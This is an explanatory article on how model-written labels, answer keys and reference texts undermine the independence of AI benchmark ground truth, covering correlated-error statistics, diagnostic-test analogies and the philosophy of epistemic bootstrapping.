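# AI-generated labels, benchmarks and reference texts, and the independence of ground truth

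## What ground truth is and how AI output enters it

Ground truth is the set of answers that evaluators treat as correct when they score an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It may consist of labels, which are judgements attached to pieces of data ("this review is positive"), the answer key to a test, or a text such as an encyclopedia article. Each of these is a "reference", meaning whatever an evaluator compares a system's output with. People used to make nearly all references. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, large language models ("models" for short), which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, have done part of this work. The systems being tested are often the same models or closely related ones, so a reference may not be independent of the system it is used to judge.

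### How a score comes about

An evaluator might test two AI systems on a ten-question geography quiz and score each by the percentage of its answers that match the answer key. System A matches the key on seven questions and scores 70%, while System B matches it on eight and scores 80%.

A benchmark is a larger version of the quiz, a fixed set of test items with answers on which different teams can compare their systems. The items should form a held-out test set, one that developers keep out of the training data, because the score is meant to predict how a system does on new questions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical procedure, in which researchers draw the training and test items at random from one source, then reuse both sets for years so that results remain comparable. Where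 correct replies can differ in wording, a person or a model judge (a model that grades other models' answers) has to decide whether a reply agrees with the key.

Suppose question four asks for the capital of Australia. System A answered "Sydney", system B answered "Canberra", and the key wrongly lists Sydney. With a correct key, A would have had six matches and B nine. The error raised A's score by ten points and lowered B's by ten, and it cannot be detected from the two percentages alone. If the correct scores had been 70% for A and 80% for B, the same error would have reversed their order.

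Ian Soboroff, who works on search evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), writes in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that any evaluation with an answer key measures "with respect to the answer key, not with respect to the universe". The same calculation would work if one treated the system's replies as the truth and scored the human author of the key against them. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) report in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* that CLAIM 2024, a reporting guideline for AI in medical imaging, replaced the term "ground truth" with "reference standard" because an assigned label may itself be uncertain.

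### Who made references before late 2022

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run every year since 1991 to compare search systems, makes labels the expensive way. Participating teams submit their systems' top results for each search topic. NIST merges these into a pool, and the person who invented the topic reads the pooled documents and marks each as relevant or not. Soboroff estimates that labeling for one track usually takes six trained contractors two to four weeks.

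Crowd work was the cheap way to collect data from people. On marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, anyone can post small paid tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West note in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that massive image datasets and large psychological experiments both rely on this labour. Test questions came from other sources, such as practice exams, which supplied many of the questions in MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice benchmark that spans 57 subjects. Other benchmark builders commissioned specialists to write new questions.

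Evaluators relied on Wikipedia and its volunteer editors for reference works. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of research on models' false statements, notes that many hallucination benchmarks draw on a narrow range of sources, including news and Wikipedia, and that many depend heavily on human annotators for ground truth.

### Six points of entry

A model can write both the test questions and the reference answers. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to write 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rated a random tenth of them, but no human expert verified the reference answers. Seven models then answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions, and three model judges from different companies graded the replies against GPT-5 Mini's answers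 on a five-point scale. GPT-5 came first with 4.48, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31.

Naser and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and so do not change the ranking. The Sydney question is a counterexample, because its wrong reference answer rewards any system that makes the same mistake. They also looked for items on which the strongest models scored badly, reasoning that a false reference answer would penalise a correct reply, and found only 1.7%. That search can find GPT-5 Mini's mistakes only where the strong models do not share them, because a shared mistake would earn high marks. The 2.96-point gap between GPT-5 and the weakest system in the study is probably too wide for such errors to matter much. The 0.17-point gap between first and second place is less secure, though GPT-5 may simply be better at engineering.

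In other cases, people supply the material and a model supplies only the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against trusting model judges, but one of its test suites has human labels for 15 of 54 directories. The other 39 have labels made by a model and calibrated against human ones. The paper concedes that this is the arrangement it argues against, and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark at all. It adds that for most of that suite, the score measures agreement with a calibrated model.

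In a third arrangement, the model suggests a label and a person confirms or edits it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites a search evaluation experiment in which people edited relevance labels suggested by Umbrela, a toolkit that prompts a commercial model to grade documents. The experimenters saw no obvious benefit over using the model alone. A person checking suggested labels also risks anchoring, which means being pulled toward the suggested answer. The human contribution to the final reference can also vary within a single benchmark. In the test and development sets of *RPC-Bench* (2026), which examines how well models understand research papers, people made 65.53% of the revisions to the answers but only 18.65% of those to the questions, and two models made the rest.

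Paid annotators may use a model without telling anyone. Veselovsky and colleagues bought 46 summaries from crowd workers in June 2023 and estimated that the workers had used a model for 33–46% of them. Buyers of such data believe that people produced it, so nobody corrects for its origin.

AI output can also enter ground truth less visibly, through selection. In one version of the Umbrela experiment, the model filtered the pool before the human judges saw it. TREC-style tests count unjudged documents as not relevant, so a relevant document that the model removes is treated as a wrong answer, even though every label in the file comes from a person. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a study of surface clues in truthfulness tests, used models to generate and pre-screen two auxiliary sets of items, but its authors then checked every released pair against written sources. That check guards against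 false answers in the remaining items but cannot restore good items that the screening removed.

Finally, a model can write the article that an evaluator checks an answer against. Factuality scoring grades a text by checking its claims against a reference source. One common form breaks a generated biography into single statements and looks each of them up in the subject's Wikipedia entry. A volunteer might paste a model's draft, including a wrong birth year, into that entry without any other editor noticing. A related model that produces the same wrong year would then get credit for a supported claim, and a model with the right year would lose a point. This could happen even if the people who built the benchmark had never used an AI tool. How often Wikipedia contains machine-written text is an empirical question.

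### Three neighbouring problems

The first problem that people confuse with this one is contamination, in which test items appear in a system's training data and the system can repeat answers it has already seen. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites models whose scores fell sharply on programming problems published after their training data ended. A contaminated test may still have a flawless answer key. New, secret questions are a good remedy for contamination, but if the same family of models writes the new answer key, it can still contain a related model's mistakes.

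Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when developers train models on model output. A sound reference would reveal this damage to the system. AI output in a reference damages the reference itself, and this can happen even if the system has not changed. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) list the two problems separately, along with contamination, in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, a catalogue of 13 ways model-based evaluation goes wrong. They also warn that both problems can occur together when developers repeatedly train a system on signals from the same model judge that later grades it.

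Human annotators also make mistakes and disagree with one another. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite a study in which two specialists independently read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth. Such disagreement need not invalidate a comparison of systems. Soboroff recalls that his colleague Ellen Voorhees found in 1998 that TREC's assessors differed in their judgements of relevance, but the ranking of the competing systems stayed the same. Random errors affect every system about equally. The concern with AI-made references is that their errors may match those of the system under test, although human labels can have this problem too.

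### Accuracy and independence

A reference is accurate to the extent that its answers are right. It is independent of a particular system if its errors are no more likely on the items that system gets wrong than on the others. A shared error is an item that the reference and the system both get wrong in the same way. Independence depends on the system being compared. The key that lists Sydney is not independent of system A, but it may be independent of a system that makes different geography errors.

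A reference can be accurate without being independent. If an answer key has 1,000 answers, of which 990 are right and ten repeat mistakes made by the system being tested, the key is 99% accurate, but the system gets credit for those ten mistakes. This hardly matters when deciding whether the system is roughly competent, but it matters a good deal when ranking it against another system whose score is half a percentage point away.

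Conversely, a reference can be independent but inaccurate, as when a typist miscopies entries at random. In dentistry, Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that specialists who read a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provide a reference independent of that X-ray. But in a study of human cadavers, the scan detected only 89% of the inflammation that tissue samples confirmed.

Both authors call a reference independent if whoever set it had no access to the data that the tested system used. This procedural definition is stricter about provenance than the statistical one, and meeting it is the usual way to get independent errors in practice. It also shows two ways to lose that independence. One is incorporation bias, in which the test's result becomes part of its own reference. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation studies*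 gives the example of a hand X-ray assessed by whether it predicts surgery on a broken finger, when the surgeons looked at the X-ray before deciding to operate. The other is a shared source of information. If a dentist and a program both study the same flat X-ray, they will both miss a lesion that the image does not show, even if neither has seen the other's answer. In 33 of the 44 AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary audited, the reference was a human reading of the same image that the program was given.

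These call for different precautions. Keeping a system's own output out of the answer key prevents incorporation bias, but the common source remains if a sibling model, trained on much the same text, writes the key instead. *Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands* (2026) used one DeepSeek model for selection and a larger one for evaluation, and acknowledges that shared training data may still affect its results.

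A search experiment shows that labels can be accurate without being independent of the systems they score. Dietz and colleagues took the systems submitted to a TREC track in 2024 and reordered their results using Umbrela's model-generated relevance judgements. The reordering improved the results when measured with human labels, so the model's judgements carried information about relevance. But when the researchers scored the reordered systems with Umbrela, twelve scored above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels.

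### Whether origin matters

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from this. Some hold that the origin of a reference matters in itself. Soboroff argues that if a model writes the answer key, the test cannot show that another system is better than that model, because a better system must depart from the key and loses marks wherever it does. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) goes further and holds that using a model to judge model output is circular by construction, so improving the model cannot fix the problem.

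On the other view, only the quality of the labels matters, and quality can be tested. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human label per item with a model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of a model with a dataset, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. The test is a sensible guard against poor labels, but because it rewards agreement with people, it cannot detect errors that people and the model share. It also does not involve the system that the labels will later be used to score.

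The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Soboroff accepts an answer key written by a model if that model has more information about the test topics than the systems being tested, for instance from training on human judgements of those topics.

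## The statistics of a test whose answer key shares the model's errors

Whether a model can safely write an answer key depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the systems being tested. On yes/no items, simple counting shows how these shared mistakes affect a score.

### Agreement between two fallible sources

Let e_s be the share of items that the system gets wrong, e_r the share that the reference gets wrong, and b the share that both get wrong. A yes/no item has only one wrong answer, so the system and the reference agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. Both are wrong on a share b of the items. To find the share on which both are right, start from 1 and subtract e_s and e_r. This subtracts the items in b twice, so add b back once, which leaves 1 − e_s − e_r + b. The two shares together give

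agreement = 1 − e_s − e_r + 2b.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, derives the rate at which any two programs that sort items into two classes agree. For a system and a reference, that rate is 1 − e_s − e_r + 2b, where e_s and e_r are their error rates and b is the share of items both get wrong. An evaluator wants to know the system's true accuracy, 1 − e_s, but observes only the agreement rate. The agreement rate minus the true accuracy is 2b − e_r, so a system scores above its true accuracy if it repeats more than half of the reference's errors and below it if it repeats fewer than half.

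Suppose a test has 1,000 items and the reference is wrong on 100 of them. Model A is wrong on 200 items, including all 100 of the reference's errors. Model B is wrong on 150, and its errors are independent of the reference's, so about a tenth of them (15) fall on items that the reference also gets wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reference both right | 800 | 765 |
| Model and reference both wrong | 100 | 15 |
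| Score | 90% | 78% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 85% |

The worse model wins by 12 points. Model A gets credit for 100 wrong answers, while model B loses credit for 85 right ones.

For any two models, the gap between their scores equals the true gap plus twice the difference between their values of b. Since b cannot exceed e_r, a key with a 1% error rate can shift the gap by up to two percentage points. Adding more items of the same kind makes the scores more precise but does not remove this shift.

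Soboroff's objection to model-written answer keys concerns the extreme case. For the model that wrote the key, e_s, e_r and b are all equal, so it scores 100% regardless of its true accuracy. A perfect system has b = 0 and scores only 1 − e_r.

### Items with many possible answers

When an item has more than two possible answers, the system and the reference can both be wrong and still disagree. Let a be the share of their joint errors on which they give the same wrong answer. Only those joint errors count as matches, so

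agreement = 1 − e_s − e_r + b(1 + a).

On yes/no items, a is 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. On four-option questions, a would be one third if each source picked its wrong answers at random. With open-ended answers, unrelated mistakes would rarely match, so a would be close to zero.

Model A still beats model B in all these cases. With four options and random wrong answers, they score about 83% and 77%. If their wrong answers never match the key's, they score 80% and 76.5%. When the key is wrong, B loses marks for correct answers, while A loses nothing on items it would have failed anyway. Checking that a system and its reference give different wrong answers is therefore not enough, because failing on the same items can also distort a ranking.

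### Reference errors that are independent of the system

If the errors are independent, b is e_s multiplied by e_r. In that case, on yes/no items with a reference that is wrong 10% of the time, a system's score is 10% plus 0.8 times its true accuracy. A perfect system scores 90%, one with 85% accuracy scores 78%, and one that guesses still scores 50%. The best systems lose the most points, but their ranking does not change. Gaps between systems shrink by a fifth, so evaluators need more items to detect them.

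The same thing happens in medicine. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* warns that researchers who ignore a gold standard's errors can underestimate a new test's accuracy. One of its examples is malaria, where the gold standard is expert microscopy, even though an individual microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown.

A model judge may err more often in one direction than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its scores equal 30% plus 0.6 times the true accuracy, so they are too high for systems with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it. Evaluators can correct the scores if they estimate both error rates from a sample that people have labelled.

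That correction works only if the judge has the same error rates for every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model because these rates may differ between models. They do differ for models A and B, since the reference accepts half of A's wrong answers and rejects none of its right ones, but accepts 10% of B's wrong answers and rejects 10% of its right ones. An evaluator who averaged these rates would correct both scores wrongly.

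### Diagnostic tests without a perfect reference

Medical researchers met these problems long before language models existed. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test can look better than it is unless doctors interpret it and establish the true diagnosis independently. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, sort the biases in diagnostic accuracy studies into five categories, including incorporation bias and bias from an imperfect gold standard.

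Incorporation bias, as in the case of the hand X-ray that surgeons consulted before deciding to operate, raises b in the formula. Suppose evaluators copy a tenth of an otherwise perfect key from a system that errs on 20% of items. Then e_r and b are both 2%, and the system scores 82% instead of 80%.

The bias can also favour an older test over a newer one. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker that doctors use to detect infection in newborns. In ten of them, the reference diagnosis included the marker that procalcitonin was being compared with, such as C-reactive protein. A benchmark whose answer key comes from an older model puts new models at the same disadvantage.

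*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference. In a realistic setting, the estimated differences in sensitivity (the share of sick people whom a test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people whom it clears) could be fairly accurate. Strong bias appeared only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not, as is the case for models A and B.

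Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that researchers can do without a perfect reference. Researchers apply two tests to people from two populations with different disease prevalence. In each population the results fall into four groups: both tests positive, both negative, and two kinds of disagreement. The four shares must add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers, six in all. These are enough to solve for the six unknowns, which are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence of the disease in each population.

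The method assumes that each test performs equally well in both populations. It also assumes conditional independence, which *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains as meaning that, once we know whether an animal is infected, one test's result does not help predict the other's. If the tests tend to miss the same sick patients and flag the same healthy ones, that adds two unknowns, for a total of eight, which six numbers cannot determine. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that tests based on the same biological principle violate conditional independence. Two language models trained on much the same text are like such tests.

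Platanios and colleagues show that if three programs make independent errors and each does better than chance, their three pairwise agreement rates determine their error rates exactly. Suppose the three are the reference, model A and model B, with true error rates of 10%, 20% and 15%. If A shares 80% of the reference's errors and B's errors are independent of both, the method estimates error rates of about 1%, 13% and 21%. These estimates look plausible, but they wrongly rank A as more accurate than B.

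When errors are dependent, infinitely many sets of error rates fit the observed agreement. Platanios and colleagues choose the set with the least dependence, and on two data sets their estimates came within a few percentage points of the truth. That choice is reasonable for programs built in different ways but poor for related models, where the evaluator is worried about strong dependence. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the same point about model judges. They may agree because each reasoned soundly, because they saw the same test items in training, or because they inherited the same habits, and an evaluator cannot distinguish these causes from agreement alone.

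### How often models share errors

Measuring b requires items whose answers are already known. The largest study so far, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used published answers from two leaderboards that rank models by benchmark score. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

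These percentages measure a rather than b. In legal questions, a can be even higher. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a benchmark question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers at a time as the key for grading the other models on Helm. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than its source, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models. The formula predicts the lower scores. A model with fewer than half as many errors as the key will repeat fewer than half of the key's errors, so it must score below its true accuracy.

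*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tests whether model judges favour systems that resemble them. It measures resemblance as agreement beyond what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. On a k-option question, this chance agreement is the product of the two models' accuracies plus the product of their error rates divided by k − 1. The measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

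Researchers gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its resemblance to each of nine judge models, which graded the free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between resemblance and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

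One of their examples is a ranking reversal like that of models A and B. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but in multiple-choice format Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 41% and Llama-3.1-70B's was 51%. The size of the inflation is uncertain because the two formats differ in difficulty. Part of it may also come from self-bias, a judge's tendency to give higher marks to text similar to its own, rather than from shared mistakes.

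Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, give the figures needed to calculate b for recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies in 400 pairs from RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known preferred reply. The models were right 92% of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they fail on the same items. For two judges with the same error rate e and correlation r, b equals e² + r × e × (1 − e). With e = 0.08 and r = 0.56, b is about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if the errors were independent.

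These judges therefore shared about 60% of their errors. If one of them wrote the key and another took the test, the second would score about 93.5% instead of its true accuracy of 92%. An equally accurate model with independent errors would score about 85%, eight points lower. These estimates are rough because each judge made only about 32 errors, and the study's 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.68.

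A mistake in the known answers would also look like a shared error, because it marks every correct judge wrong. This matters most for accurate judges, because bad labels may account for many of their few apparent errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a different task, in which 15 small models estimated quantities. The size of the models' errors correlated strongly across items, at about 0.65 in the more robust calculations. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the average error per item by only 5.3%. Bad labels were not the main cause of the shared errors in that task, but they could still be in RewardBench.

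Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority label from 100 human annotators per item. The models erred on 28–36% of 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. At that correlation, both models in a typical pair are wrong on roughly 19% of items (b), compared with 11% if their errors were independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected under independence.

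Some developers hope to get a clean key by keeping only the items on which several models agree. In Kohli's data, the nine models agreed on 319 items, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. A key made from those answers would give all nine models a perfect score. However, a third of Kohli's items came from those that people disagreed on most, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

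Language models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research. A surprising event also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, which raises the correlation.

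In some subjects, shared errors are rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) combined four models from different families and found that all four never gave the same wrong answer on any of 530 mathematics problems. They did on six of 198 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In one of the six, all four models reported an energy per mole when the key gave it per gram. Two of the models can share an error that the other two do not make, so b for a pair may be higher than these counts suggest.

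### Using another company's model as the reference

Evaluators often try to avoid shared errors by using a reference or judge from a different company. The evidence suggests this helps somewhat in certain settings but does not restore independence.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much several features of a pair of models raise the chance that their wrong answers match. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points, while the wrong answers of two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. A company's name is evidently a poor guide to where its model's errors come from. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they gave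 the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The later studies mostly agree. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In a fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) added an auditor from Google's Gemma family to a system built on Alibaba's Qwen models, but this did not lower the share of certified verdicts that were wrong. The errors of the Gemma judge and the larger Qwen judge were more alike than those of the two Qwen models of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues' results for small open models were less consistent, with models from the same family sharing more errors on one dataset and fewer on another.

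The judges' errors may be correlated because the judges receive the same instructions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that mixing model families does not restore independence when the judges share a prompt. But Hossain and colleagues varied the style of the prompt and saw no difference in correlation on RewardBench. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge, but could not separate the effects of shared training, unstated grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters.

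Differences in capability seem to reduce shared errors more than differences in developer do. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors became, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. The correlation is lower partly because the error rates differ. If one judge errs on 11% of items and another on 34%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed about 0.5, even if the weaker judge makes every error the better one does.

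Using a weaker model as a judge to get more independent errors also means that the test needs more items. The small open judges in that study were right only 66% of the time. Even if their errors were fully independent of the systems under test, a true five-point gap between two systems would appear as 1.6 points, and detecting it would take roughly ten times as many items.

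## The philosophical argument about sources that vouch for themselves

Few people would accept a model's perfect score on a test as evidence of accuracy if the model also wrote the answer key. But epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have had trouble saying exactly why the score is poor evidence, because several obvious explanations would also imply that people shouldn't trust their own eyes.

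### The driver and the gas gauge

The standard example comes from Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver named Roxanne has a working gas gauge but no evidence about whether it works. When it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full, then notes that the reading matched the contents of the tank. She repeats this many times with different readings, records a match every time, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

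Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Titelbaum explains in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010) that every step meets this standard. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "F". The gauge is reliable too, so she is justified in believing that the tank is full. It follows logically from these two beliefs that the reading matches the tank, and generalising from many such matches is ordinary induction. On this theory, she can therefore conclude that the gauge is reliable without ever looking into the tank. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping.

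The problem does not depend on induction. In Titelbaum's variant, Roxanne knows beforehand that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. One reading gives her one match, which rules out "always wrong", so she deduces that the gauge is always right.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that it affects any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Cohen called this the problem of easy knowledge. One of his later examples does not involve a track record. A table looks red, so you conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is not a white table under red light. But a white table under red light would have looked the same. Someone who treats a model's labels as the truth can similarly conclude from a "positive"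 label that a review is positive, and therefore that it is not a sarcastic complaint that the model misread.

### What the driver did wrong

According to Titelbaum, bootstrapping is flawed because it would allow a "no-lose investigation". An investigation of a claim is no-lose if the investigator starts without justification for the claim and knows in advance that she will not end up with justification for its denial, and that she will end up with justification for the claim if it is true. He holds that a correct theory of justification does not permit this, apart from a few odd cases such as memory loss. The underlying idea is that an inquiry that cannot count against a conclusion cannot support it either. Titelbaum traces this idea through Karl Popper back to Francis Bacon.

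He illustrates this with a king who wants to know whether a visiting jester is the ladies' man he is rumoured to be. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully, or to invent convincing ones if he has had none. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. The king still has no better reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard an evening of such stories even if it were false.

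Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which a person knows that she is conscious can produce no other result, yet nobody thinks it defective. Titelbaum replies that a conscious person is already justified in believing that she is conscious, so she does not gain her justification from a test that cannot fail. By the same reasoning, a developer who has already verified a model's labels by other means can reuse them to check that the software still runs properly. This circular test adds no evidence that the model is accurate, but the developer is not relying on it for that.

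Jonathan Weisberg argues in *Bootstrapping in General* (2010) that Roxanne's mistake is reusing her conclusions as evidence. His "No Feedback" rule forbids drawing conclusions from some evidence and then using them to support a further claim that the evidence does not support by itself. Briesen notes in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* (2013) that Roxanne's inductive step breaks this rule. Her evidence is a list of gauge readings, which does not support any conclusion about the gauge's accuracy until she adds beliefs about the tank that she took from the gauge.

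Evaluators can apply Weisberg's rule by rewriting each entry in an answer key as a record of where it came from. For example, "the review is positive" becomes "the model labelled the review positive". A score of 90% then means that the model's answers matched its own labels on 90% of the items.

In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp object that Weisberg's ban is too broad and that more modest restrictions are enough to rule out Roxanne's reasoning. An example from ordinary science supports them. A physicist can assume that a gas's pressure times its volume equals a constant times its temperature, calculate the constant from one set of measurements, and test the law on a second set. The test uses a constant that was calculated by assuming the law, but the second set of measurements could still have contradicted the law.

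### What a model's agreement with itself can detect

A model scored on its own labels is in a slightly better position than the gauge, because its answers can contradict each other. Language models often choose words partly at random, so two runs on the same question may give different answers.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 reviews as positive or negative. It is always right on 700 and always wrong on 100 sarcastic ones. Each run guesses at random on the other 200, so the model's true accuracy is about 80%. An evaluator uses the first run's labels as the answer key and runs the model again. The two runs agree on the 700 easy reviews, the 100 sarcastic ones and about half of the remaining 200, so the model scores about 90%.

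The missing ten points come from the 100 reviews on which the two runs disagree. One of the two labels for each must be wrong, so at least 100 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of at least 5%. The evaluator can therefore refute a claim that the model is 99% accurate. But the score counts all 100 sarcastic reviews as correct. If the developer makes the model repeat its first answer, the score rises to 100% while the accuracy stays at about 80%.

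Whether this is a no-lose investigation depends on the claim being tested. Comparing the two runs can count against the claim that the model is accurate, because the runs may disagree, but not against the narrower claim that the model has no systematic errors, because the model repeats such errors in both runs. Titelbaum's principle therefore implies that agreement between the runs does not support this narrower claim.

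Alvin Goldman drew the same distinction for eyesight. If vision were unreliable at random, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it would produce many inconsistent beliefs and people would stop trusting it, but they might never notice if its errors were systematic. Some philosophers conclude that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false, a condition called sensitivity. Few still accept this as a general theory of knowledge, partly because it rules out some ordinary inductive knowledge. Sensitivity is easier to defend as a requirement for tests, since a test for some kind of error should give a different result when that error is present.

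Evaluators can catch some systematic errors by asking related questions. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital may also say that the country's parliament sits in the capital and that the parliament is in Canberra. These answers cannot all be true, although the contradiction does not show which one is false. A model whose mistakes were consistent with one another would pass this check. James Van Cleve similarly argues that coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together as a system, leaves Roxanne's reasoning as easy as before.

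### Sources that nobody can check from outside

The best defence of circular evidence starts from the fact that people cannot check perception without using it. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines checking someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. You can look for yourself, ask another person or set up a camera, but eventually somebody has to look at the bird, the photograph or the dial of an instrument. Alston thinks memory, introspection and reasoning are probably in the same position. He calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source.

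Arguments that rely on a source to show that the same source is reliable are epistemically circular. They differ from logically circular arguments, whose premises include the conclusion. Suppose a person lists a thousand perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% were true and infers that perception is reliable. Her premises do not include that conclusion, but she relied on it when she trusted her senses to check the beliefs.

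Alston argues that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. Seeming to see a goldfinch, with no reason for doubt, may be enough to justify you in believing that one is there. If so, you do not first need to be justified in believing that eyesight is reliable, and you can use your perceptual beliefs as premises in an argument that it is.

Van Cleve adds that any theory strict enough to forbid bootstrapping will lead to scepticism. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes the familiar dilemma behind this worry. It seems that we cannot trust our senses until we have reason to think them reliable, and cannot get such a reason without first trusting them. A second source only postpones the problem, because that source needs checking too.

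This defence remains controversial. Bondy argues that Alston's version and a related one by Michael Bergmann both face serious difficulties. According to a paper in *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), Alston himself still thought that circular arguments could not give beliefs about basic sources every kind of standing we might want for them. Such an argument also does not help anyone choose between sources, because it can be made for any source. Alston remarked in 1993 that even crystal-ball gazing could be shown to be reliable by its own track record, if it were reliable.

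Even if Alston and Van Cleve are right about perception, their defence gives little support to scoring a model on its own labels. A language model is not a basic source for most of what benchmarks test, because a person can check its answers by reading the review, consulting an atlas or running the program. The comparison with perception would be closer if models began to answer questions that no person or instrument could check. Bergmann also accepts that circular reasoning cannot restore trust in a source once there is reason to doubt it. Someone who doubts her colour vision cannot settle the matter by looking at more colours. Evaluators have specific reasons for doubt, including the measured overlap between models' errors, and they usually run a test because a system's reliability is in question.

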